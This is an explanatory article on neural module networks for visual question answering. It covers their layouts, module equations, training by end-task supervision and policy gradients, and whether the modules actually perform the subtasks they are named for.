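# Neural module networks: how they compose named sub-networks, and whether the modules do what their names say

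## What is a neural module network, and what does it promise?

A neural module network is a machine-learning system that assembles a new neural network for each question it receives. It builds that network from a set of small networks called modules, each named for one subtask, such as finding dogs, picking out black things or counting. Researchers first built these systems for visual question answering, where a computer answers an ordinary-language question about an image, and later applied them to passages of text. Their appeal is transparency, because if every module performs the subtask it is named for, the sequence of modules and what each one passed to the next explain the answer.

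### One question, worked through

Take the question "Are all the dogs black?" and a photograph of two dogs, one black and one brown. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use the following layout for the same thought put as a statement, "All the dogs are black":

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

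A layout is the choice of modules for one input and the way they connect. Many papers call it a program, and it is read from the inside out. The module find[dogs] marks the dogs in the image, and filter[black] keeps only the marks on black dogs. Each count module turns a set of marks into a number, here two for all the dogs and one for the black dogs. The equal module compares the two numbers, and since they differ the answer is "no". The word in square brackets specifies what a module detects, so find[dogs] and find[cats] are two versions of the same kind of module. A separate component, the layout predictor, turns the question into the layout. In the earliest systems this was a grammatical parser with some hand-written rules; later systems use a trained network or a language model.

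The module find[dogs] passes an attention map to filter[black]. An attention map is a set of weights that marks what a module has selected. In the model of Subramanian and colleagues, an object detector first proposes boxes around the things in the picture, and the attention map gives each box a probability. Ideally, the two dog boxes get probabilities near 1 and the sofa gets one near 0. Other systems assign weights to a grid covering the whole image or, for text, to the words of the passage. Anything one module passes to another is called an intermediate output, including attention maps and the numbers that count modules produce. Because attention weights vary smoothly instead of switching between yes and no, a training procedure can calculate how a small change in find[dogs] would have changed the final answer.

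A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. For a neural module network, an example typically consists of an image, a question and the right answer, with no box around the dogs and no label marking one of them as black. When the system wrongly answers "yes", the training procedure adjusts the parameters of the trainable modules in the layout to make "no" more likely. Training only on final answers, without labels for the intermediate outputs, is called end-task supervision.

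The usual argument that find[dogs] will learn to find dogs under this kind of training is that the same module, with the same parameters, appears in many layouts. "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "What colour is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?". A find[dogs] that marked sofas would spoil the answers to many questions about dogs, so training would push it away from sofas. This is plausible, but training constrains the module only through the answers.

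### Where the idea came from

The design comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) contrasts it with two older ways of answering questions about images.

One of these was the single network. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Question Answering*, describe the standard arrangement, which is still common: one encoder turns the image into numbers, another does the same for the question, a fusion step combines the two, and a decoder produces the answer. The network follows these same steps for every question. Andreas and colleagues objected that different questions need different processing. Answering "Is this a truck?" takes one piece of information from the image, while "How many objects are to the left of the toaster?" takes several steps, and there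 is no upper limit on how many steps a question can require. They also pointed out that vision researchers routinely start a new network from the first layers of one trained for image classification. Since parts of networks were already being reused across tasks, it seemed reasonable to build a collection of reusable parts.

The other tradition used logic. A program called a semantic parser translated the question into a logical formula, which the system evaluated against a list of discrete facts about the scene. The steps were explicit and could be recombined, but the facts had to be listed before reasoning could begin, and the rules of inference were fixed in advance. The Berkeley group kept the parser and the recombinable steps but had the steps operate on attention maps and image features. The 2016 survey *Visual Question Answering* singled out this use of logical structure over continuous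 visual features as a significant contribution.

The group's next paper, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), dropped the fixed rules for choosing a layout. Instead, the system learned to choose among candidate layouts, again from answers alone. The paper applied the same kinds of module to both images and a geographical database.

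Later summaries of the first neural module network, from 2015, tend to omit a second network that ran alongside the modules. It read the whole question and made its own prediction, and the final answer was a weighted average of that prediction and the modules' prediction. The parser reduced "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" to the same expression, although one answer should be "kite" and the other "kites". The second network could use the full wording to tell them apart. Because it had been trained on many questions, it could also guess that a bear was brown when the picture was poor. On a set of natural photographs, the modules alone reached 42.7% accuracy and the combination reached 54.8%, so a good part of the system's success on photographs depended on a component with no readable steps.

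The family has since grown to include systems such as ViperGPT and VisProg, which prompt a language model to write a short program that calls ready-made vision models. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) counts both as recent progress in neural module networks. In *Explain Before You Answer*, Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025) survey more than 100 studies of this broader kind, which they call compositional visual reasoning. They contrast it with "monolithic" systems, which map an image and a question to an answer without showing any intermediate steps.

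### The three promises

People who call these networks transparent usually mean three separate things at once, and a system can have one of these properties without the others.

The layout is supposed to show which steps the system took. In the dog example, it shows a comparison of two counts, one taken after a filter for black. In one sense the layout does this by design, because the modules ran in the order shown. But it shows only that a module labelled filter[black] ran, not whether that module did any filtering.

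People are also supposed to be able to read each module's output. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) defines transparency as the ability to examine the intermediate outputs and understand at a high level what the modules are doing. A 2017 system by Justin Johnson and colleagues gained a great deal of accuracy with modules that exchanged large blocks of numbers instead of attention maps, but people can't interpret those blocks by looking at them. Some methods reconstruct a picture of what a module attended to after the fact. Mascharka and colleagues tried one on a module that was locating a brown cylinder, and the picture changed when they replaced a later module that identified colour with one that identified size. Their own design forces every module that selects objects to output an attention map, but its modules for extracting a property such as colour still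 pass on features that can't be displayed on the image.

Finally, a person should be able to trace an error to one module. Suppose the system wrongly answers "yes" for the photograph of the black dog and the brown dog. Perhaps find[dogs] missed the brown dog, making both counts one, or filter[black] let both dogs through, making both counts two. The answer is the same either way, but the attention maps show which module failed. Mascharka and colleagues did something similar. They saw that their attention maps were too coarse to separate objects standing close together, so they doubled the resolution in each direction. The model then correctly identified a cylinder that it had taken for a sphere.

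Tracing errors in this way requires more of the modules than the other two promises do, because each module has to perform only its own step. If find[dogs] marked only black dogs, the system would still correctly answer "How many black dogs are there?" The filter[black] module would have nothing to remove, and the correct answer would hide the fault. Subramanian and colleagues make the general point that once several steps have collapsed into one module, it is hard to tell which module caused a mistake.

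The promises have changed little in ten years. Ke and colleagues write that intermediate outputs show a system's decision path and allow targeted debugging. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) says that early neural module networks improved interpretability, citing the Berkeley work.

### What a name guarantees

Andreas and colleagues, who were more careful about module names than many who cite them, warned in 2015 that the labels are "a notational convenience" and do not specify behaviour. Before training, detect[cat] is no more a recogniser of cats than of couches or dogs, and combine[and] is not fixed to compute an intersection rather than a union. The modules acquire their behaviour as a by-product of training. A footnote in the 2016 paper makes the same point by comparison with formal semantics, which takes the meaning of each basic function as given,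 whereas in a module network the behaviour of these functions is "itself unknown".

The 2015 paper reported that the modules had specialised as hoped. As evidence, it described colour detectors and attention shifts behaving as expected on simple images of coloured shapes, and showed a few worked examples in a figure. This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a count of how often each module gets its part right.

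There are, then, at least three different grounds on which someone might claim to know what a module does.

A programmer may have written a module's behaviour by hand. Mascharka and colleagues did this for the logical operations. Their And module takes the smaller of two attention weights at each point of the image, their Or module takes the larger, and neither has learned parameters. In the 2016 Berkeley system, a module named lookup puts all its attention on one database entry, such as the one for Georgia, using a predetermined match between words and entries. The operation these modules perform is therefore known, but whether their output is correct also depends on their input. The And module marks "left of the cube and right of the sphere" correctly only if the two maps it receives have marked those regions correctly.

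Or someone may have tested the module after training. Mascharka and colleagues generated 1,000 images and 10,000 questions with software that records where every object is, and checked whether the centre of each attended region fell on the right object. In their first model, the modules picked out 86% of what they should have (recall), but only 41% of the regions they attended to were correct (precision), largely because they also attended to the background. After the researchers penalised stray attention and raised the resolution, recall rose to 99% and precision to 98%. Subramanian and colleagues had annotators mark the output that each module should give for 536 examples about photographs and 215 about text. They measured what they called module-wise faithfulness, the degree to which each module's output matches what its name and inputs call for, and found that training on answers alone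 did not produce it. A test of this kind supports claims about inputs like those in the test, but gives much weaker evidence about others.

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, compare modules to the functions of a computer program, each "meant to perform a particular subtask". The comparison is apt up to a point, but training, rather than a programmer, fills in the body of a module, so the module's name records only what the designer intended it to do.

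In the layout for the dogs, a programmer can write code for the comparison of two numbers and for a simple version of count that adds up the probabilities. But nobody can write a rule that picks out dogs, or black dogs, from pixels, so those two modules have to be learned, and the whole explanation depends on them.

### The datasets

How well researchers can test a module depends mainly on whether the dataset includes the correct intermediate outputs. Six datasets recur in this literature.

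- SHAPES, which Andreas and colleagues made for their 2015 paper, has 244 yes-or-no questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes, with 15,616 images.
- VQA contains more than 200,000 images, with three questions per image and ten human answers per question. Most of the questions need only a step or two.
- CLEVR, by Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, consists of computer-generated scenes of simple objects with about 700,000 training questions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) notes that each question comes with a program of steps such as filter, relate and count, and each image with a full description of the scene.
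- NLVR2, by Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, has 107,292 examples in which a system must judge whether a human-written sentence is true of a pair of photographs.
- DROP, by Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, has 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of them on American football or history, that require counting, sorting or arithmetic.
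- SQOOP, by Bahdanau and colleagues, asks whether one letter or digit stands left of, right of, above or below another in a small image. Training covers only some pairs of characters, and the test uses the remaining pairs.

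## What does each module compute?

Andreas and colleagues introduced the first neural module network in 2015. It had five types of module: *attend*, *re-attend*, *combine*, *classify* and *measure*. Later papers renamed *attend* to *find*, *re-attend* to *transform*, and *classify* to *describe*.

### The five original types

Before any module runs, an image-recognition network divides the picture into a grid and describes each position with a list of numbers, called features. Most modules pass attention maps over this grid to one another. The last module in the layout outputs candidate answers, called labels, such as "yes" or "yellow", each with a probability.

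| Type | Takes | Gives | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend (find) | image features | attention map | attend[red] marks red things |
| re-attend (transform) | one attention map | attention map | re-attend[above] moves the marks upward |
| combine | two attention maps | attention map | combine[and] keeps what both maps mark |
| classify (describe) | image features and one attention map | labels | classify[color] names the colour of the marked region |
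| measure | one attention map | labels | measure[is] gives "yes" if the map marks anything |

The designers fixed only the form of each computation, and the behaviour in the last column had to come from training. The module attend[red] has one weight per feature. At every position, it multiplies each feature by its weight and sums the products, so a position scores high when its features match the weights. The module attend[dog] does the same computation with different weights.

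The module re-attend[above] is a small two-layer network in which every position of the new map can depend on every position of the old one. It doesn't receive the image. Its structure doesn't favour upward movement over any other rearrangement, and because the positions share no weights, it has to learn "above" separately for each one.

The *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes combine as merging two maps into one with a learned filter. Its versions can include combine[and] and combine[except], which should keep the regions that one map marks and the other doesn't. The classify module averages the image features, giving more weight to the marked positions, and predicts a label from that average. The measure module receives only the map, so the weights in a 2015 map may add up to any total. Two dogs can then contribute twice the weight of one, and measure[count]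 can learn to turn the total into a number.

On SHAPES, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, eight modules formed 164 different layouts, and attend[red] obviously ought to mark the red shapes. VQA, which has photographs and free-form questions, required 1,995 modules, and some of their names are hard to interpret. For "Is the bus full of passengers?", the system combined attend[bus] with attend[full] and correctly answered "yes", although "full" doesn't pick out a region of a photograph. For "Where does the tabby cat watch a horse eating hay?", the layout was classify[where](attend[watch]), which omits the cat, horse and hay. To check whether attend[watch] marks the right region, someone must first decide which region that is.

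### A worked example

The preprint gives this layout for the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?":

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

Suppose the image is a 3 by 3 grid with four shapes in it.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | empty | red square | empty |
| Middle | green square | blue circle | empty |
| Bottom | red circle | empty | empty |

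The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that every module does what its name suggests. For simplicity, "above" means the position directly above, and combine[and] takes the smaller of two weights at each position.

```
attend[circle]    re-attend[above]   attend[red]       combine[and]
0.0  0.1  0.0     0.2  0.8  0.1      0.1  0.9  0.0     0.1  0.8  0.0
0.2  0.8  0.1     0.9  0.0  0.1      0.1  0.1  0.0     0.1  0.0  0.0
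0.9  0.0  0.1     0.0  0.0  0.0      0.8  0.1  0.0     0.0  0.0  0.0
```

The first map marks the two circles, in the centre and at the bottom left. The re-attend[above] module moves every row up by one, so its map marks the two places directly above a circle. Separately, attend[red] marks the red square and the red circle. Only the top centre scores high in both the re-attend[above] and attend[red] maps, and combine[and] gives it min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8.

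The last step is to turn this map into an answer. Training alone determines what the measure module computes in the 2015 paper, but Andreas and colleagues give a formula in their 2016 paper for a module called exists, which does the same job. For each label, exists multiplies the largest weight in the map by one learned number and adds another to get a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the learned numbers were 10 and −5 for "yes" and both 0 for "no", a largest weight of 0.8 would give "yes" a score of 10 × 0.8 − 5 = 3 and "no" a score of 0. The probability of "yes" would then be e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 0.95.

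If a blue square replaces the red one, the weight of attend[red] at the top centre drops to 0.1, the largest weight in the combined map is also 0.1, and the probability of "yes" falls to about 0.02. The red circle at the bottom left doesn't cause a wrong "yes", because no circle lies below it.

### The equations of a later version

By 2018 the modules had become more general. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) defines them as follows.

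| Module | Takes | Equation | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | no map | `a_out = conv2(conv1(x) ⊙ W c)` | yes |
| Transform | map a | `a_out = conv2(conv1(x) ⊙ W1 Σ(a ⊙ x) ⊙ W2 c)` | yes |
| And | maps a1, a2 | `a_out = minimum(a1, a2)` | none |
| Or | maps a1, a2 | `a_out = maximum(a1, a2)` | none |
| Answer | map a | `y = W1ᵀ (W2 Σ(a ⊙ x) ⊙ W3 c)` | yes |
| Compare | maps a1, a2 | `y = W1ᵀ (W2 Σ(a1 ⊙ x) ⊙ W3 Σ(a2 ⊙ x) ⊙ W4 c)` | yes |

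Here x is the grid of image features, a_out is the new attention map, and y is a list of scores, one per possible answer. The sign ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, and Σ sums over all positions of the grid. Each W is a table of learned weights, and conv1 and conv2 are learned filters that slide over the grid. Every module has its own weights, even where the symbols are the same.

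The textual parameter c is a list of numbers that encodes the relevant words of the question. In 2015, attend[red] and attend[circle] were separate modules with separate weights. Here a single Find module replaces both, and c determines what it detects. Suppose that conv1 has learned to describe each position by two numbers, redness and roundness, and that a red square gets (0.9, 0.1). For the word "red", W c might be (1, 0). Multiplying the two pairs entry by entry gives (0.9, 0), and if conv2 adds the entries, the red square gets a weight of 0.9. For "circle", W c might be (0, 1), and the same position gets a weight of 0.1.

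This saves many parameters, but it makes a module's name a less reliable guide to what the module computes. A network first processes the question forwards and backwards, producing a vector for each word, and the system then computes c as a weighted average of these vectors. The vector for "red" therefore also depends on the words around it. A Find module that receives "red" may also receive information that the question is about circles, and nothing in the equation prevents the module from using it.

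Transform adds one term to Find, Σ(a ⊙ x), which summarizes the marked region by multiplying the features at each position by the attention there and summing the results. The module then uses this summary to search the whole grid again. The sum discards the region's location unless the features encode it, and without a location no module could learn "right of". Feng notes in the lecture slides *Neural Module Networks* that the 2017 predecessor of this system dealt with this problem on CLEVR by appending two coordinates to the features at every position.

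The Answer module replaces three earlier modules (for counting, checking existence and describing), and Compare replaces four. Answer can count or name a colour depending on c, so its name no longer identifies a single subtask. Later tests showed that how a system counts affects whether its other modules do what their names say.

Unlike the other modules in this list, And and Or have no trainable parameters, so training does not change what they compute. Hu and colleagues also define a Filter module, which applies And to an incoming map and the output of Find, so the only weights it uses are Find's.

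Neural module networks have used "and" for three different operations: a learned filter in 2015, a product of weights in Andreas and colleagues' 2016 paper, and a minimum in 2018. On the 3 by 3 grid, the product would give the top centre 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability of "yes" would be 0.90. The difference grows as the layout gets longer. If four maps each give a position 0.8, their minimum is 0.8 but their product is 0.41, so multiplying many maps can leave a low weight on an object that every module found.

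### Training the modules together

Nobody trains the modules one at a time. Because the last module always outputs probabilities for the possible answers, the assembled network as a whole gives a probability to the right one. Training adjusts the parameters θ of all the modules to maximise

`Σ log p(right answer | question, image; θ)`

where the sum runs over all training examples. This quantity is the log-likelihood of the answers, and in the first systems it was the entire objective. No term in it refers to what attend[red] marks.

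The modules take on separate roles because each one uses the same weights in every layout where it appears. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues write in *Neural Module Networks*, a set of slides on the 2015 system, that context alone drives module specialisation.

If re-attend[above] in the grid example has learned nothing and passes its input on unchanged, the system looks for red circles. Each cell of this table shows the probability the system assigns to "yes".

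| Image | Right answer | re-attend[above] works | re-attend[above] changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square at the top | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blue square at the top | no | 0.02 | 0.95 |

In the image with the red square, the system still correctly answers "yes" despite the broken module, because the red circle at the bottom left produces the same answer. Training therefore has no error to correct. In the image with the blue square, the system is confidently wrong. The answers can reveal what re-attend[above] does only if the training set contains images like the second one.

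Even then, the correction may change the wrong module. It flows backwards through the layout, starting from the largest weight in the combined map, at the bottom left. That weight is the minimum of 0.8 from attend[red] and 0.9 from the unshifted circle map. A minimum depends only on its smaller input, so this example lowers the weight that attend[red] gives to a red circle and leaves re-attend[above] unchanged. If combine[and] multiplied its inputs instead, both modules would change. Training may still correct the module at fault, because other examples will push attend[red] back, and the misplaced corrections should average out over many questions.

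How well this works also depends on how often a module occurs. Andreas and colleagues found that some weights were updated far more often than others, and that training went substantially better with a method that sets a separate step size for each weight. On SHAPES, eight modules made up 164 layouts, so each had to work in many contexts. Among the 1,995 modules for VQA, one for an uncommon word, such as attend[llama], has far fewer contexts to constrain what it computes.

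The training objective sometimes rewards a module for departing from what its name suggests. The 2016 paper reports that its model generally attended to the correct region of a photograph but tended to include a broad window around it. This helps with "Where is the cat?", because the answer lies in the cat's surroundings. If find[cat] marked only the cat, as its name suggests, its output would be less useful to the describe module that comes next.

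### Attention maps or blocks of features

Modules can influence one another only through the outputs they pass on, so the format of those outputs limits how far one module can take over another's work. An attention map on a 14 by 14 grid has 196 numbers, one per position. A feature tensor has many numbers at each position. With 128 per position, the width that Mascharka and colleagues use inside their modules, a tensor on the same grid has 25,088 numbers.

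In the 2017 system that Justin Johnson and colleagues described in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, modules pass feature tensors to one another. One part of the system writes the layout, and another, the execution engine, assembles and runs the modules. As Mascharka and colleagues describe it, modules for different operations share one generic design, and high-dimensional features pass through the entire network. A module can therefore pass on an object's colour, size and surroundings along with its location, and a later module can use any of this information, including details that the operation it is named for doesn't require.

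Transparency by Design, a 2018 system by Mascharka and colleagues, kept Johnson's component for writing layouts and his list of operations but redesigned each module for its task. The Attention module, which corresponds to attend, multiplies the image features by the incoming attention map, runs the result through two layers of filters, and reduces it to one number between 0 and 1 at each position. The Relate module, for relations such as "left of", uses filters that reach across the whole image, because an object on the far left can affect which positions should be marked on the far right. The Same module, for questions such as "Is anything the same color as the small cube?", compares the marked object with every other object in the scene. All three output attention maps, and each module has to use the map it receives. Mascharka and colleagues criticised earlier designs that made attention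 optional, because a network may then learn not to use the marked region at all.

Transparency by Design also changed how the weights are scaled. Many systems, including the one in the 2016 Berkeley paper, apply softmax to the map, which forces its weights to add up to 1. If a picture contains one car, the car can get the full weight of 1, but two cars get only one half each. If there is no car, the positions in the map still share a total weight of 1. In Transparency by Design, each position is weighted independently, so two cars can both get 1, and an empty street can get 0 everywhere.

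Mascharka and colleagues compare these systems' accuracy on CLEVR, the dataset of computer-generated scenes. Their table also includes a 2017 module network by Hu and colleagues, which preceded the 2018 system described above.

| System | Passed between modules | All questions | Counting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neural module network (2015) | attention maps | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Hu and colleagues' network (2017) | attention maps | 88.8% | 68.5% |
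| Johnson and colleagues' execution engine (2017) | feature tensors | 96.9% | 92.7% |
| Transparency by Design (2018) | mainly attention maps | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| People | | 92.6% | 86.7% |

Until 2018, these figures suggested that making intermediate outputs readable reduced accuracy. Transparency by Design removed that objection for CLEVR, partly because Mascharka and colleagues trained the modules with the correct layout for every question, which the CLEVR generator supplies. The model's accuracy doesn't show that modules are necessary, because MAC, a system without specialised modules, reached 98.9% on the same questions.

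A network can also answer accurately when its attention maps are inaccurate. The initial version of Transparency by Design answered 98.7% of the questions correctly, but only 41% of the regions it attended to were right. On the objects alone, this precision was 95%. Mascharka and colleagues suggest that the later modules could ignore the stray marks on the background, so the marks never caused a wrong answer and training never removed them. The penalty on attention raised precision to 90% and recall to 92%, but accuracy on the questions fell slightly, to 98.5%. Accuracy rose to 99.1% only with the finer grid.

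The penalty more than doubled the precision of the maps and left the answers almost unchanged, so the accuracy of the answers would not have revealed how poor the first maps were. The precision measure covers the Attention modules but not Relate or Same, and it counts a region as correct when its centre of mass falls on the right object, whatever the region's outline.

A narrow format also doesn't ensure that each module performs only its own step. Most modules in Transparency by Design receive the image features directly as well as the map, so that no information is lost in long layouts. A Relate module could therefore also use colour. The original re-attend module could not, because it received only a map.

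### The first results

Andreas and colleagues tested the 2015 system on SHAPES and on VQA, with very different outcomes.

On SHAPES, the module network answered 90.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A baseline that combined image features with a network reading the question reached 65.3%, barely above the 63.0% from always giving the more common answer. The module network's advantage was largest on the questions that need the most modules. It reached 92.4% on those with five and 85.2% on those with six, while the baseline did no better than the constant answer. The group's later slides include a stronger baseline at 76.5%, which narrows the gap to 14 points. In this experiment, even the network that produced the image features learned only from the answers, so the result is good evidence that the general approach can work.

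The 90.6% average is weaker evidence about any single module, because nobody checked what the individual modules produced in the cases it covers. In one mistake that the paper shows, the system answered "yes" to the question "Is a red shape blue?" The layout applies combine[and] to the maps from attend[red] and attend[blue], which should never overlap. Perhaps one of the attend modules marked a shape of the wrong colour, combine[and] kept something that only one map marked, or measure[is] responded to an almost empty map. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

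On the photographs of VQA, the modules alone scored 42.7% on the development portion of the test set, below the 48.8% of a baseline labelled "LSTM" (a long short-term memory network, which reads a sentence word by word). Another baseline, which scored 53.7%, is labelled "VIS+LSTM", which suggests that the plain LSTM received only the question and not the image. If so, the modules did worse with the photograph than a system without it. They scored lower on yes-or-no questions (69.4% against 78.2%), on numbers (30.7% against 35.7%) and on everything else (22.7% against 26.6%). Andreas and colleagues attributed the weak yes-or-no results to overfitting, meaning that the system had learned peculiarities of its training examples, and suggested redesigning the measure module.

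The complete 2015 system reached 54.8% because it added an LSTM of its own. Both figures come from the November 2015 preprint. The conference version, *Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), followed in June 2016, and the group's other paper of that year reports 58.6% for the complete system on the development portion and 58.7% on the final test. That comparison has no separate figure for the modules. Feng's slides list a new source of image features for the conference version, a network fine-tuned to write captions, so the increase may not be due to better modules.

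### The path around the modules

The 2016 survey *Visual Question Answering* calls averaging the modules' answer with the LSTM's a workaround. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) describes the LSTM as "blind" because it predicts an answer from the question alone.

In the preprint, the system combines the probabilities from the modules and the LSTM using a weighted geometric average. It raises each probability to a power that sets its share, multiplies the two, and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, suppose the question is "What color is the bear?" and the photograph shows a black bear. The modules find the bear and give "black" 0.6 and "brown" 0.4, while the LSTM, trained on many questions about bears, gives "black" 0.1 and "brown" 0.9. With equal shares, "black" gets √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.24 and "brown" gets √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60. After rescaling, the system answers "brown" with a probability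 of 0.71.

Someone who inspects the layout would see attend[bear] mark the bear and classify[color] favour "black", but neither step accounts for the answer. The reverse case is harder to notice, because if attend[bear] marked a tree and the LSTM still produced the correct "brown", the layout would seem to explain the answer. The shares also vary between questions, because the system computes them from the text and the image. A reader would need them and the LSTM's own prediction to know how much of an answer the modules account for.

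The LSTM also affects training, because it and the modules are trained together on the final answer. When the LSTM alone makes the right answer nearly certain, the error is small, so a mistaken attend[bear] is hardly adjusted. The modules therefore learn least from the questions that are easiest to guess. VQA may contain many of these, and according to the 2016 survey, many VQA questions need little composition or reasoning.

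Later designs moved or removed this path. According to Feng, the conference version adds the LSTM's output to the last module's internal representation, and further layers compute the answer from the sum. The modules no longer make a separate prediction that can be compared with the final one. The 2016 system with learned layouts has a similar extra layer, which Andreas and colleagues added so that the model could use facts such as "most bears are brown". Transparency by Design has no such path, because its final classifier receives only the last module's output.

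## How are the modules and their order chosen for each input?

The first layout predictor was a parser with hand-written rules that stayed fixed during training. Later systems learned more of the mapping from question to layout. This made them more flexible, but they had to learn which steps a question needs while their modules were still learning to perform those steps.

### Rules over a parsed sentence

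For their 2015 system, Andreas and colleagues used the Stanford Parser, an existing program that finds the grammatical relations between words in a sentence. Turning "Is there a circle next to a square?" into a layout takes three steps.

1. The parser works out which word depends on which. It also reduces words to their base forms, so "were" becomes "be".
2. The system keeps the part of the sentence connected to the question word and drops function words such as "a". This leaves `is(circle, next-to(square))`.
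3. Fixed rules replace the parts of this expression with modules. The innermost words become attend modules. Anything in between becomes re-attend if it has one input and combine if it has two. The outermost word becomes measure for a yes-or-no question and classify for any other.

The finished layout has the same form as the earlier one for a red shape above a circle.

The rules fix the layout before training starts, so the modules can learn by backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The loss is a number that is high when the system gives the right answer a low probability.

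The drawback is that training can't correct a parsing mistake. Andreas and colleagues checked the first 50 parses in the VQA training set by hand and judged that 80–90% of the parses for questions about simple properties were correct. They gave no figure for more complicated questions, whose parses more often included irrelevant words. For example, "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" became `be(people, likely)` instead of the intended `is(people, work)`. This layout has a module for "likely" and none for "work", so training adjusts the "likely" module to help answer a question about work.

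The parser did much worse on the long questions of CLEVR. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) ran the Berkeley group's 2016 parsing code, written for VQA, on random CLEVR questions. They print ten examples. In four, the parser failed and returned a placeholder, including for the short question "The tiny cube has what color?" For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", the parser returned three fragments, none of which included the cylinder.

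### Choosing among candidate layouts

In 2016, Andreas and colleagues kept the parser but used it only to propose layouts, and trained a small network to choose among them.

1. The system collects the nouns, verbs and prepositional phrases attached directly to the question word or to a form of "to be". Here these are "cities" and "in Georgia".
2. It turns each of them into a fragment of a layout. An ordinary noun or verb becomes a find module, a proper noun becomes a lookup module, and a preposition becomes a relate module applied to the module for its noun. This gives find[city] and relate[in](lookup[Georgia]).
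3. It forms subsets of the fragments, joins the members of each subset with an and module, and puts either a describe or a measure module on top. Two fragments have three non-empty subsets, so this question has six candidates.
4. The small network scores each candidate, using an encoding of the question and a list of the modules in the candidate. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Scoring a candidate layout takes little computation because it doesn't involve the image or the database, but running one takes a lot. So during training, the system samples one layout according to the probabilities and runs only that one. Backpropagation can then train the modules in that layout, but not the network used to choose it.

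### Why a discrete choice blocks backpropagation

Suppose layout A has a score of 1.2, layout B has a score of 0.9, and the system runs the layout with the higher score. Raising B's score to 1.0 doesn't change the answer, because A still runs. The gradient with respect to the score is therefore zero, so training can't use it to adjust the scores. A small change has an effect only when the scores are tied, where it can switch the system from one layout to the other. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) illustrates the same problem with a choice between 0 and 1, where the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Drawing a layout at random doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the result is still either A or B.

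Reinforcement learning offers a way around this: try a layout, see how large the loss is, and make that layout more or less probable as a result. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) write out the method in *Learning to Reason*. The quantity to minimise is the average loss over the layouts that the system might draw:

```
L(θ) = E[ loss(l) ],   with l drawn from p(l | q; θ)
```

Here l is a layout, q is the question, θ stands for all the parameters, and E is the average over draws. Written out, the average is the sum of p(l) × loss(l) over all layouts. Differentiating each product gives loss(l) × ∇p(l) + p(l) × ∇loss(l), where ∇ means "the gradient of". Since ∇p(l) equals p(l) × ∇log p(l), the whole expression is again an average over draws, and a sample of M layouts can estimate it:

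```
∇L(θ) = E[ loss(l) · ∇log p(l | q; θ) + ∇loss(l) ]

      ≈ (1/M) Σ ( loss(l_m) · ∇log p(l_m | q; θ) + ∇loss(l_m) )
```

This is the policy-gradient estimate, or REINFORCE. The ∇loss term trains the modules by ordinary backpropagation. The other term trains the layout predictor and requires only the value of the loss, not its gradient with respect to the choice of layout.

Suppose layout A has probability 0.6 and a loss of 2.0, while layout B has probability 0.4 and a loss of 0.2. B is better, so training should raise its score. With softmax probabilities, the gradient of log p with respect to B's score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 when the system draws B and −0.4 when it draws A. Training moves each score opposite to its loss gradient.

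| Layout drawn | Estimated gradient for B's score | With a baseline of 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| A (probability 0.6) | 2.0 × (−0.4) = −0.80 | 0.72 × (−0.4) = −0.29 |
| B (probability 0.4) | 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.12 | −1.08 × 0.6 = −0.65 |
| Average | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The average is negative, so B's score rises in the long run. But in the middle column, drawing B slightly lowers its score, because any positive loss lowers the score of the layout that was drawn. Hu and colleagues drew one layout per question (M = 1), which makes such misleading updates common. They therefore subtracted a baseline, a running average of recent losses, from each loss. In the last column, the baseline is the expected loss, 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.28. The average stays the same, but both draws now raise B's score.

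The 2016 system also used a single draw. Its reward was the log-probability of the right answer, although the paper's text calls it the negative log-probability. Learning to choose the layout raised accuracy on VQA from 58.7% to 59.4%. The system had few kinds of layout to choose from there, because it did best with layouts made only of `find`, `and` and `describe` modules. On GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about US geography, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.3%, a difference of about seven questions. The gain was larger, from 35.7% to 42.9%, on a version of GeoQA that distinguished "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", for which the system has to choose between different kinds of layout.

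### Writing the layout one module at a time

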